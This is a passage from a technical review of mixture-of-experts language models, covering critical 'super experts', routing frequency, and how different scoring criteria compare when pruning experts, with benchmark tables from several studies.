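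A single weight in each expert seems to account for most of the effect. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a research note from the company Ceramic.ai, Wesel (2025) set one weight to zero in each of the same three Qwen3 experts. The model then produced gibberish, and its attention to the first token fell. The other MoE models he tested stayed coherent when he zeroed the weights that looked most critical. Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is different because its developers balanced the load over whole batches, which lets experts specialise more, but he did not train any models to test this.

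### Which experts qualify

To find super experts, Su and colleagues run a model on sample text and record the largest absolute value in each expert's output, before the gate weight scales it. An expert qualifies if this value

- is above the 99.5th percentile for all experts in the model
- is more than a tenth of the largest value in the model
- occurs in a layer that helps create the massive activations.

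| Model | Super experts | Experts in total | Their layers | Their largest output values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 6,144 | 1, 2, 3 | 430–744 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15,677 | 8–35 | 67–616 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1,782 | 3, 4 | 462 and 1,424 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 256 | 1 | 5,600 |

(The totals for the two DeepSeek models seem to include experts for layers that have none, namely the first three in DeepSeek-R1 and the first in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The correct totals would be 14,906 and 1,716.)

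The same experts qualified on English, Chinese, mathematics and code. In Qwen3, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they also stayed the same after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. These sets were far more stable than the standing committees that Wang and colleagues found in routing records. Most members of those committees changed between MMLU questions and web text.

The ten super experts in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, are a mixed group. Five are shared experts and the other five are routed.

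### Removal compared with random controls

Su and colleagues silenced the super experts whenever the router selected them. As controls, they silenced the same number of experts chosen at random, either from the whole model or from the super experts' layers. The table gives average benchmark scores (in percent) and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model and measure | Unmodified | Super experts silenced | Random experts silenced | Random experts in the same layers silenced |
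|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, nine standard benchmarks | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 70.21 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, same benchmarks | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 | 60.18 |
| Mixtral, same benchmarks | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 67.68 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, five harder benchmarks | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 | 68.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1, five harder benchmarks | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 | 75.51 |
| Qwen3, perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 | 8.70 |
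| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Mixtral, perplexity | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.86 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1, perplexity | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The random removals hardly changed anything, so the damage does not come from losing just any few experts, even in the same layers.

The extent of the damage depends heavily on the test. Qwen3 still averaged 55% on the standard benchmarks, most of which are multiple-choice, but its score on school mathematics fell from 90% to 42%. When it had to reason at length, it solved none of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The contrast is even sharper for DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell almost to zero although its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Its loss rose by 0.44 nats per token, which cuts the probability of the right token by about a third. Qwen3's loss rose by 1.93 nats per token.

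This is probably because perplexity measures one prediction at a time on text that someone else wrote, so the model always continues from a correct passage. When it writes its own solution, every mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. DeepSeek-R1 ended one answer by writing "the" over and over. It also scored 5% on a set of four-option science questions, where guessing would get about 25%, so it probably often failed to give any usable answer.

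The result for DeepSeek-R1 is also harder to interpret than the others because five of the silenced experts are shared. Each of its MoE layers has one shared expert and 256 routed ones, so a random control would almost always contain only routed experts, which run on a small fraction of tokens. Dai and colleagues had already found that disabling a shared expert greatly harmed a much smaller model. A fairer control would silence five shared experts in other layers, along with five routed ones. Qwen3 and Mixtral have no shared experts, and both of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's super experts are routed, so their results do not have this problem.

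Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, replicated the finding in DeepSeek-V2-Lite with a different intervention, blocking the super experts and letting the router choose replacements. Accuracy on nine tasks was still 8.9 points lower than when they blocked two other experts from the same layers. Blocking expert 54 in layer 3 alone lowered accuracy by 5.2 points compared with a control, while perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76. In the same model, deleting half of the routed experts with one of the better pruning methods lowered accuracy by 6.0 points.

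The cause of the repetition is less clear. Su and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-1B, a small dense model with similar critical weights, and found that features linked to those weights respond strongly to the marker that ends a text. They infer that a model without its super experts can no longer tell where to stop. But when Wesel zeroed the three weights in Qwen3, the end marker became about 16 percentage points more likely, and at ordinary settings the model often stopped immediately. It produced the gibberish only when he made its word choice much more random than usual. The interventions differ, since zeroing one weight leaves the rest of the expert intact, but an inability to stop cannot explain both results.

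### How often the router selects them

Aleksandrov and colleagues measured how often the routers of two models selected super experts while the models labeled online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on. Qwen3's three super experts were each selected for roughly 0.6% to 8% of tokens, which is 0.1 to 1.3 times the 6.25% (8/128) expected under even routing. Two of the three were among the less-used half of experts in their layers.

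The lower figure is about what one would expect from an expert that runs only at the sink. The inputs averaged 153 tokens, so an expert selected once per input would have a frequency of 1/153, or 0.65%. The frequency of such an expert depends mostly on the length of the text. In a passage of 2,048 tokens it would be 0.05%, although the later tokens would depend on the expert just as much.

However, low frequency does not identify super experts. *PRIME* (2026), which describes a method for pruning and merging experts, classifies 24.5% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts as having near-zero use on its sample. That is about 1,500 experts, while the model has three super experts.

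Some super experts are used often. In gpt-oss-20b, Aleksandrov and colleagues identified two, expert 5 in layer 6 and expert 5 in layer 17. Each receives more than a third of all tokens, about three times the even share. DeepSeek-R1's five shared super experts process every token by design.

The evidence for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is indirect. Ali and colleagues compared eight criteria for choosing which half of the experts in each layer to delete. Only routing frequency selected expert 54 in layer 3, which is therefore in the less-used half of its layer. Even total gate weight did not select it, probably because the router gives it a large weight on the few tokens where it matters most. When they kept this expert and otherwise pruned by frequency, accuracy rose by 5.5 points with one sample of calibration text and 5.3 with another.

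Aleksandrov and colleagues ran a similar test on versions of Qwen3 that they had adapted to the labelling task by training extra input vectors while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In two of these versions, deleting the less-used half of the experts in each layer made every answer unreadable, even though those experts had received only 11% and 5.5% of the routing mass, respectively. When the researchers kept the super experts and deleted the same number of other experts instead, the task scores recovered to 0.803 and 0.768 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.816 and 0.805 before pruning.

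The model can still produce readable answers after losing some of its super experts. In the unadapted Qwen3, the same rule deleted two of the three, experts 68 and 92, but the answers stayed readable and the score rose from 0.466 to 0.575. In the first adapted version, the rule deleted the same two super experts, and no answers were readable. The rule also deleted somewhat different sets of ordinary experts in the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the role of the remaining super expert. Whenever the rule deleted all three super experts, no answers were readable.

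### Large outputs that matter little

Low frequency cannot identify super experts, and large output size alone is not enough either. Although large outputs are part of the definition of a super expert, some experts with very large outputs are dispensable.

Su and colleagues found several experts in the last layers that they call "outlier experts". Silencing three of them in Qwen3's last layer raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, and silencing two in layer 25 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised it only from 6.31 to 6.32. Silencing outlier experts did not cause repetition in Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1 either. Which experts are outliers also changes with the text.

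Their position explains much of the difference. No attention layer follows the experts in Qwen3's last layer, so an extreme output there can affect only the prediction at its own token. The same output in layer 2 can affect every later token through attention in the 45 layers that follow.

However, the outlier experts' outputs seem to be smaller than the super experts'. In the list of Qwen3's largest outputs, the third super expert has a value of 430, and the next expert has 63.5. If the list covers all layers, every outlier expert's output is less than a sixth of the smallest super expert's. The outlier experts' outputs are still far above the 99.5th percentile, which is 7.3. They therefore show that an unusually large output can be unimportant, but not whether this is true of outputs as large as a super expert's.

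The super experts of gpt-oss-20b are better evidence of that. Their largest output values are about 43,000 and 53,000, compared with at most about 800 in Qwen3, and the router selects them often. Yet when Aleksandrov and colleagues silenced both, the unadapted model's score on the labelling task rose from 0.631 to 0.660. Among the adapted versions, the largest drop was from 0.784 to 0.726. Silencing Qwen3's three super experts, by contrast, left it with no useful answers.

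Each attention head in gpt-oss-20b can discard weight it does not need through a learned option to attend to no token. This option takes between 13% and 70% of the attention, depending on the layer. A Qwen3 head has no such option and must put the weight on some token. In the gpt-oss-20b layers the researchers examined most closely, silencing the super experts reduced the first token's share of attention from 12.5% to 1.1%, and nearly half of what it lost went to the built-in option. Aleksandrov and colleagues limit their conclusion to this task and text. Their task requires only short labels, while the most severe damage in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 appeared in long solutions.

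Even in Qwen3, training can remove the dependence without changing any of the model's weights. One adapted version had 500 trained vectors that its attention heads could use in every layer. All three of its super experts had outputs below 1, it had no massive activation or ordinary sink, and silencing the three experts only lowered the score from 0.807 to 0.803. However, this version was much worse outside the task, with a perplexity of 275 on Wikipedia text instead of 7. All three super experts stayed active in two further training runs that differed only in random seed, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

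Some models seem to have no super experts. Ali and colleagues found none in OLMoE or in Moonlight, a model with nearly the same layout as DeepSeek-V2-Lite. OLMoE's hidden states contain much smaller values, so the researchers also tried a version of the rule that ignores absolute size. This version identified expert 9 in layer 1, but blocking that expert lowered performance by only 0.17 points more than blocking a random one, which is well within the margin of error. Developers can also try to prevent the phenomenon. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how the developers of LongCat-Flash added penalties during training to suppress massive activations and attention sinks.

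### Why a single-token test can miss a super expert

Engmann and colleagues silenced one expert at one token and measured the loss there, so their audit could easily have missed super experts. A super expert mainly affects the tokens after the sink. Silencing it at the first token under this method captures only the change in the prediction of the second token. By any later token, the sink is already in place, and the expert's output there is usually unremarkable.

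An expert's importance per use has to include its effect on the loss at later tokens. Silencing Qwen3's three super experts throughout a text raises the loss by 1.93 nats per token. If all of this increase came from silencing them at the first token, three selections would account for about 3,950 nats in a 2,048-token passage, or more than 1,300 nats each. A loss measured only at the first token would miss almost all of this. The real figure per selection is probably lower because these experts also run at other tokens.

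Engmann and colleagues also didn't test the layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite that contain its two super experts. They tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26, and the super experts are in layers 3 and 4. This is less of a problem for their OLMoE results, since Ali and colleagues found no super experts in that model. To include super experts, the audit would need to test the layers where massive activations form, silence experts at the first few tokens and add up the change in loss over the rest of the passage.

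## Pruning experiments that compare frequency with other scores

Engineers who shrink MoE models indirectly test expert importance on a large scale. They score every expert, permanently delete the lowest-scoring quarter or half, and measure what the model can still do. If frequency were a good guide to importance, deleting the least-used experts would do little harm. This is roughly what happens when engineers delete few experts and count selections on text that resembles the task they care about. Otherwise, pruning by frequency usually does more harm than pruning by scores that include the size of an expert's output, and it can leave a model unable to write a working program.

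### Why engineers began with the least-used experts

An MoE model runs only a few experts per token but has to keep all of them in memory. According to *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning* (2024), Mixtral-8x7B takes up about 88 GB, most of it for the experts.

Early pruning methods fitted a model to a single task. *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2022) describes a long-tailed pattern in which a few "professional" experts contribute most to any one task. Its method drops the weaker experts during fine-tuning until, by the halfway point, only the most professional one remains and the MoE model has become a small dense model. Two years later, Muzio and colleagues used selection counts to prune general language models. Experts that rarely run are easy to do without only if they are not unusually important when they do run.

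In *MoE-Pruner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how evenly six models use their experts. Models whose experts began as copies of one dense network, such as Mixtral, tended to use them fairly evenly. Models trained from scratch, such as OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, used them less evenly, and Xie and colleagues suggested that deleting the least-used experts could shrink these models without loss. They did not test this, because their method removes individual weights inside experts and they applied it to Mixtral models.

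Later results contradict the suggestion. Liu and colleagues counted how often OLMoE selected each expert on C4, the web text collection that Xie and colleagues also used, and deleted the 8 least-used of the 64 experts in every layer. OLMoE's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 68% to 28%, and its score on a set of programming tests fell from 34% to zero.

### Sixteen criteria on Mixtral

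In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 criteria for choosing which experts to delete from Mixtral. Four use only the model's weights, four use routing records, four use the experts' outputs and four use gradients. The researchers scored the experts on C4, deleted one from every layer, trained the remaining model briefly and repeated the process. For each criterion, they deleted the lowest-scoring experts in one run and the highest-scoring in another.

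EAN, the total size of an expert's outputs, did best. Removing half the experts raised the perplexity of the instruction-tuned Mixtral from 7.8 to 10.0 with EAN and to 13.7 with random deletion.

Jaiswal and colleagues report that criteria based on outputs and gradients work better than selection counts. They plot the results for counts without listing the numbers, but two other results suggest that routing information worked nearly as well. One of their criteria finds the two experts in a layer that share the most input tokens and deletes the less-used one. It uses only routing records, and perplexity reached only 10.4 at the same pruning level. In a separate comparison, deleting half the experts lowered benchmark accuracy by 20.5 points when they were chosen at random, 13.8 with the routing-based method of Muzio and colleagues, and 13.1 with EAN. The 13.8 figure comes from the earlier paper,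 so the test conditions may differ. EAN is also a total over all the tokens an expert receives, so its success is partly due to frequency.

Much of EAN's advantage came from rescoring the experts after each round. In the base version of Mixtral, without extra training, perplexity at 50% pruning was as follows.

| | Random deletion | EAN |
|---|---|---|
| All experts deleted at once | 17.1 | 14.7 |
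| One expert per layer at a time, with new scores each round | 15.9 | 10.4 |

A low benchmark score after pruning does not always mean that the deleted experts held the knowledge being tested. After Jaiswal and colleagues used EAN to delete 37.5% of Mixtral's experts at once, the model scored 14% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. They argue that pruning mainly damages a model's ability to follow instructions. Consistent with this, adding worked examples to the prompt or fine-tuning the model recovered much of the loss.

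### Larger models and heavier pruning

In models with up to a trillion parameters, Lasby and colleagues compared frequency and EAN with their own score, REAP, which is the average of gate weight times output size. They deleted the experts all at once, without retraining. They calibrated on samples of code or, for the two largest models, on a mix of code and tool use. The table gives average results (in percent) on programming tests.

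| Model | Experts deleted | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25% | 58.0 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
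| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 63.1 | 28.4 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three scores perform almost equally well when used to remove a quarter of the experts. When removing half, pruning by frequency lowers performance by about 11 points, compared with 2 for REAP. In the two largest models, pruning by frequency is clearly worse even at 25%, and at 50% it removes nearly all programming ability.

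Adding the size of the output, as EAN does, recovers most of what frequency loses. The further gain from EAN to REAP is usually smaller, although it reaches 14 points in Kimi-K2. REAP both weights outputs by the gate and divides by the number of selections, so the comparison cannot show which change helped.

Lasby and colleagues designed REAP to protect rarely used specialists, and their multiple-choice results suggest that this helps. They calibrated Qwen3-30B-A3B on code, deleted a quarter of its experts and tested it on general questions, where the unpruned model scores 72.1%. The score fell to 60.0% when they pruned by frequency, 60.3% by EAN and 66.5% by REAP. Frequency and EAN are both totals, and pruning by them kept the experts that code uses most and deleted experts that other subjects need.

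### When the sample text lacks a skill

Liu and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which nobody knows what the pruned model will be used for. They scored the experts of four models on half a million tokens of C4, deleted a quarter of the experts in every layer, and ran 16 benchmarks covering programming, writing, mathematics and general knowledge. They tested MAN, an expert's average output size per selection, and MSAN, a variant that squares the size before averaging. The table shows the average benchmark scores in percent.

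| Model | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | REAP | Better of MAN and MSAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 39.6 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 44.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 23.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 65.4 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.4 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 61.9 | 70.7 |

The better of the two new scores beat the strongest earlier one in every model, by 4.0 points on average. Much of that average comes from Qwen3, which gained 8.8 points, while the other three models gained 2.3 on average. Choosing the better new score after seeing the results also slightly inflates the gains. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MSAN did best, and MAN did worse than EAN.

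Pruning Qwen3 by frequency left most of its abilities almost unchanged but eliminated one. This pattern is visible in its scores on individual kinds of test (out of 100), but not in the averages.

| Test | Unpruned | Frequency | REAP | MAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 87.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 86.8 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 80.2 | 19.6 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.3 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 93.7 |
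| Writing (WildBench) | 64.4 | 63.2 | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| Multiple choice, eight tests | 73.7 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 72.7 |

Pruning by frequency did better than pruning by MAN on writing and multiple-choice questions. It failed on programming and harder mathematics, and the sample text, C4, may explain why. C4's developers removed every web page that contained a curly bracket to keep out program code. LaTeX, the usual format for solutions to harder mathematics problems, also uses curly brackets. Experts for code and LaTeX would therefore receive few tokens from C4, and their low frequency would make them look dispensable however much they contribute when they run.

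Selection counts therefore worked largely as they should in this case, keeping roughly the experts with the highest total importance on ordinary prose. The average in the first table counts heavily against this choice because programming makes up a third of it. Someone who wanted a small model only for writing might have preferred pruning by frequency.

That holds only for light pruning. When half of Qwen3's experts were deleted by frequency, the model solved no school mathematics problems and scored 1.5 on writing. When they were deleted by EAN instead, it solved 66% and scored 53. Super experts may be part of the reason. Pruning half the experts by frequency can delete two of Qwen3's three super experts, whereas EAN would be more likely to keep them because their outputs are very large. Losing them is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 can still give readable answers without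 those two.

### The calibration text can matter more than the score

Totals such as frequency and EAN depend more on the sample text than averages per use do, and benchmark results from Liu and colleagues show how large the effect can be. The table gives EvalPlus scores (in percent) after they deleted a quarter of the experts, using either web text or code as the sample text.

| Model | Unpruned | Frequency, web text | Frequency, code | MAN, web text | MAN, code |
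|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 34 | 0 | 34 | 1 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 55 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 44 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 87 | 25 | 82 | 34 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87 | 0 | 86 | 87 | 87 |

Switching the sample from web text to code restores the performance of frequency-based pruning in all four models, completely in OLMoE and almost completely in Qwen3. In Qwen3, MAN performs almost equally well with either sample. In the other three models, it fails on web text almost as badly as frequency does, and the choice of text matters far more than the choice of score. An average per use does not depend directly on how often the router selects an expert, but it still depends on which tokens the expert receives. Lasby and colleagues also found that programming ability collapsed when they calibrated on C4, and some of their pruned models scored zero.

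MAN's advantage over REAP also shrinks with a better calibration sample. When Liu and colleagues calibrated on code and ran all 16 benchmarks, the better of MAN and MSAN beat REAP by only 0.3 to 1.7 points, depending on the model and the share of experts deleted. The gap fell from 8.8 points to 1.7 in Qwen3 with 25% of experts deleted.

Jaiswal and colleagues, by contrast, say that selection counts do not depend strongly on the calibration text, though they give no figures. Both findings could be right. Jaiswal and colleagues studied Mixtral, which has only 8 large experts per layer and uses them fairly evenly. The models in the later study have 64 or 128 experts per layer, so more of them could go almost unused on one kind of text.

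### Pruning for one known task

A score that depends on the sample text is useful when the purpose of the pruned model is known. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, using code as the sample for programming tests and mathematics problems as the sample for mathematics tests. They ranked nine scores on each of four tests and averaged the ranks.

Frequency ranked third of nine scores in OLMoE, ahead of REAP and MAN. It did poorly in the other models, and it ranked last in three of the six combinations of model and pruning level. Scores that combine frequency with gate weight and output size did better. The proxy damage score, or a variant that squares the gate weight and output size, ranked first in three of the six combinations, and REAP, EAN and MAN each ranked first in one.

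No score is best in every case, and many of these rankings rest on small differences. With a quarter of its experts deleted, Qwen3 got between 85.1% and 87.1% on EvalPlus, whichever of the nine scores was used. LiveCodeBench had 182 problems, so the difference between 1.1% and 2.2% for OLMoE is two problems. Liu and colleagues computed each score on a single sample of text, so their results don't show how much the rankings would change with another sample. The results are clearer with half the experts deleted. On MATH-500, ERNIE then got 55% after pruning by frequency and 68% after pruning by REAP or MAN.

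### Frequency beside random deletion

Neither Lasby and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested random deletion, so their results don't show whether a score that performs poorly is still better than random deletion. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* reports random deletion for 22 combinations of model, task and pruning level. In every case, the calibration text matched the task and consisted of the unpruned model's correct solutions.

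The paper's own method, OptEP, jointly chooses which experts to keep in a layer. It gives each expert a number between 0 and 1 that scales the expert's router score. An optimiser adjusts all these numbers together to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original, and OptEP keeps the experts with the highest numbers. Trying every set would be feasible in Mixtral, where there are 70 ways to keep 4 of 8 experts, but not in a layer with 128 experts, where there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64.

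The table gives a selection of the results, in percent.

| Model and test | Experts kept per layer | Unpruned | Random | Frequency | REAP | OptEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | 96 of 128 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | 64 of 128 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 52.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, MATH-500 | 64 of 128 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, MATH-500 | 32 of 128 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 76.1 | 83.5 |
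| Qwen3-235B, MATH-500 | 64 of 128 | 97.6 | 0.6 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, MATH-500 | 48 of 128 | 97.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, LiveCodeBench | 96 of 128 | 65.3 | 22.4 | 32.2 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| Mixtral, GSM8K | 6 of 8 | 47.6 | 20.2 | 9.0 | 23.6 | 25.3 |
| Mixtral, GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 47.6 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 12.9 |

The first row is the best evidence for frequency. Deleting a random quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts left it unable to solve any programming problems, while deleting the least-used quarter did no measurable harm. Selection counts from text that matches the task clearly help identify which experts the task needs.

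Routing frequency stops being a sufficient guide as pruning gets heavier, and the change can be abrupt. Qwen3-235B solved 93% of the MATH-500 problems with the 64 most-used experts in each layer, but almost none with the top 48. With 48 experts chosen by REAP, it solved 94%. Over all 22 combinations, frequency beat random deletion in 16, tied with it in 2 and lost in 4. REAP beat frequency in 21.

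Random deletion may be an unusually weak baseline in Qwen3-30B. Deleting a random quarter of each layer's experts removes at least one of the model's three super experts 58% of the time. A fairer baseline would keep those three and choose randomly among the others.

In Mixtral, pruning by frequency scored lower than random deletion on both the mathematics and programming tests when two experts were deleted per layer. Mixtral's single super expert may explain this. If the router seldom selects it, pruning by frequency would always delete it, whereas deleting two of the eight experts at random would delete it a quarter of the time. This would also explain why the mathematics score hardly changed when pruning by frequency deleted four experts instead of two. Jaiswal and colleagues likewise found that removing either of two experts in Mixtral's early layers made performance drop abruptly. Repeating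 the frequency pruning while keeping the super expert would test this explanation.

OptEP uses a token weighting that stops heavily used experts from dominating the error. The version with this weighting, which supplied the figures in the table, did better than the version without it in 16 of the 22 combinations. Its largest gain was 9 points, in Qwen3-235B on programming, and its largest loss was 5 points, in Qwen3-30B on mathematics. Reducing the influence of frequency therefore helps more often than not, even when the sample text matches the task.

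### Choosing experts for each prompt

All these methods produce one fixed list of experts to delete. In *KEEP*, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) argue that no fixed list can work well across subjects once more than half of the experts are deleted. They measured saliency, a score built from gate weight times output size, on 24 prompts about mathematics, code, science, writing and general knowledge. In three recent models, the top quarter of experts for a single prompt accounted for 84–94% of that prompt's total saliency. One list for all the prompts accounted for only 64–82%.

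Expert rankings made for one subject often transfer badly to others. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the half of the experts with the highest saliency on mathematics accounted for 93% of total saliency on mathematics, 82% on code and 53% on writing. A random half would account for about 50%.

KEEP therefore picks a new set of experts for every request.

1. The full model reads the prompt, and the system counts how often the router selects each expert.
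2. A simple linear formula, fitted in advance for each layer, turns these counts into a prediction of how much each expert will contribute to the answer.
3. The model writes its answer using only the experts with the highest predictions.

The second step is needed because the model uses partly different experts when it processes the prompt and when it generates the answer. The top quarter of experts by saliency on the prompt and the top quarter on the answer overlap by only 57–59%.

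When the model keeps half of its experts, KEEP preserves at least 99% of its average score on five tests of mathematics, science, knowledge and programming, while REAP's fixed list lowers the score by 6 to 8 points. When a quarter remain, KEEP loses about 9 points in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 2 to 3 in the other two models, while REAP loses between 26 and almost 40. Part of this difference exists because KEEP processes the prompt with all the experts. In a fairer comparison, REAP also does this and applies its list only to the answer. This recovers up to 10 of the lost points, so most of KEEP's advantage remains. However, KEEP leaves the unused experts in slower memory or on disk rather than deleting them.

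Its first step uses selection counts. When Kleinegger and Alistarh chose experts directly from their statistics on the prompt, saliency captured more of the answer's total than frequency did. This advantage disappeared when they fed the statistics into the fitted formula, so they used frequency, which takes fewer resources to record. The counts seem to indicate the type of prompt. The formula can then predict which experts will contribute to the answer, and these may not be the ones selected most often on the prompt.

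It also predicts a total, each expert's share of all the gate-weighted output in the answer. How often an expert runs during a single answer is a legitimate part of how much that answer depends on it. Frequency becomes misleading when engineers measure it on one body of text and use the model on another.

### What deleting whole sets cannot show

Removing a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B means deleting 1,536 of them. If the model then fails, the benchmark score is not enough to tell which of the deleted experts mattered. A few could be responsible. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the loss of a single super expert caused much of the damage. So even when pruning by frequency gives poor results, most rarely used experts may still be dispensable.

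To learn more about individual experts, researchers could take two lists, such as those from frequency and MAN, and set aside the experts that appear on both. Swapping the remaining experts between the lists in small groups would show whether the difference in performance comes from many experts or a few. The results would still be somewhat ambiguous, because an expert's value can depend on which others remain in the model.

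A harmless deletion is also ambiguous, because a replacement may have compensated for the expert's removal. This ambiguity matters for understanding what the expert does, but not for saving memory.

Redundancy among experts can make a poor pruning score look good. According to *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning*, an earlier study deleted two random experts from each of Mixtral's layers, a quarter of the total, and performance on MMLU fell by only 7%. Even a score unrelated to the experts' importance would seem fairly successful on that test. Redundancy does not explain the results for Qwen3-30B on programming, where deleting a random quarter of the experts eliminated the model's ability. Pruning by frequency, REAP or OptEP preserved that ability, so each score must have identified experts that the task needs.

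## When an expert's importance depends on which others remain

An expert that can be deleted from a complete model without harming performance may cause severe damage if it is deleted after other experts are gone. A single number per expert, whether a selection count or the measured effect of an ablation, cannot capture this difference.

### Two duplicates and a specialist

Suppose a layer has three experts and runs one of them per token. A and B are exact copies, and the router sends 490 of every 1,000 tokens to each. C handles the other 20, which need a skill that A and B lack. If an expert is removed, the router sends its tokens to a remaining expert, and tokens from A or B go to the other copy if it is still there. Removing C raises the loss on each of its tokens by 2 nats, and removing both A and B raises the loss on each of their tokens by 0.5 nats.

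| Experts deleted | Rise in loss over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| A, or B | 0 nats |
| C | 40 nats |
| A and C, or B and C | 40 nats |
| A and B | 490 nats |

Ablating the experts one at a time makes A and B look useless, although they handle 98% of the tokens, and makes C look vital. An engineer who used these results to delete two experts would choose A and B, the worst possible pair. Ranking the experts by frequency reverses this order. An engineer who deleted the least-used experts would wrongly choose C if only one had to go, but would make the best choice if two did, deleting C and one of the copies.

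No score that rates identical experts equally can identify the right experts to delete both when deleting one and when deleting two. Deleting one without increasing the loss requires the copies to score below C, but deleting two with an increase of 40 nats requires C not to score above the copies. The choice of the second expert therefore has to depend on which one was deleted first.

This also happens in real networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small digit-recognition network in which two units overlapped in function. When both were removed, the network misclassified more than half of the examples of one digit that it still recognised with either unit removed alone. However, a harmless ablation does not always mean that another component duplicates the removed one. Engmann and colleagues found that silencing seven of the eight experts active at a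 token in OLMoE's early layers had little effect on average.

Removing two experts can also do less harm than removing either one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, give an example with three equally weighted experts whose outputs are 8, 3 and 10, so that the layer's output is their average, 7. If the survivors share the weight and no replacement runs, deleting the experts one at a time shifts the output by 0.5, 2 and 1.5. The two that look safest to delete are therefore 8 and 10, but deleting both leaves 3, a shift of 4. Deleting 3 and 10, the two that look most harmful, leaves 8, a shift of only 1. Writing y for the original output and W for the total weight of the deleted experts, the change is

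Σ gᵢ · (Eᵢ − y) / (1 − W), summed over the deleted experts.

The outputs 3 and 10 lie on opposite sides of 7, so their terms partly cancel.

Song and Zheng still rank experts by a single number, the exact change in the layer's output when an expert is deleted, including the effect of rerouting. With half its experts deleted according to this score, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 40.1% on nine tasks, compared with 34.5% using REAP, 27.9% using frequency and 44.8% unpruned. Measuring single deletions more accurately can therefore help a great deal, although Song and Zheng caution that even an exact score for each deletion does not guarantee a good choice of which set to delete.

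### Interactions between experts that run together

The simplest way to include interactions is to add a term for each pair:

cost of deleting i and j = cost of i + cost of j + interaction of i and j.

The interaction between copies A and B is +490 nats. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Meets Synergy*, derive interaction terms from a second-order approximation of the loss. A positive term means two experts overlap, and a negative one means each corrects errors the other would introduce. They estimate the terms from gate weights, outputs and gradients at tokens where both experts run.

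Tseng and colleagues use a simpler estimate that needs no gradients. Their method, HOPE (Higher-Order Pruning of Experts), starts from the combined size of the contributions that a token loses, and squares it:

(Σ gⱼ · ‖Eⱼ‖)², summed over the deleted experts that the token would have used.

If two deleted experts make contributions of size 2 and 3 at different tokens, the squares add up to 4 + 9 = 13. If they contribute at the same token, the contributions are added before squaring, which gives 25. The extra 12 is the interaction, and it discourages deletions that make one token lose several large contributions at once.

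1. Run the model on sample text and, for every pair of experts active at the same token, record the product of their weighted output sizes.
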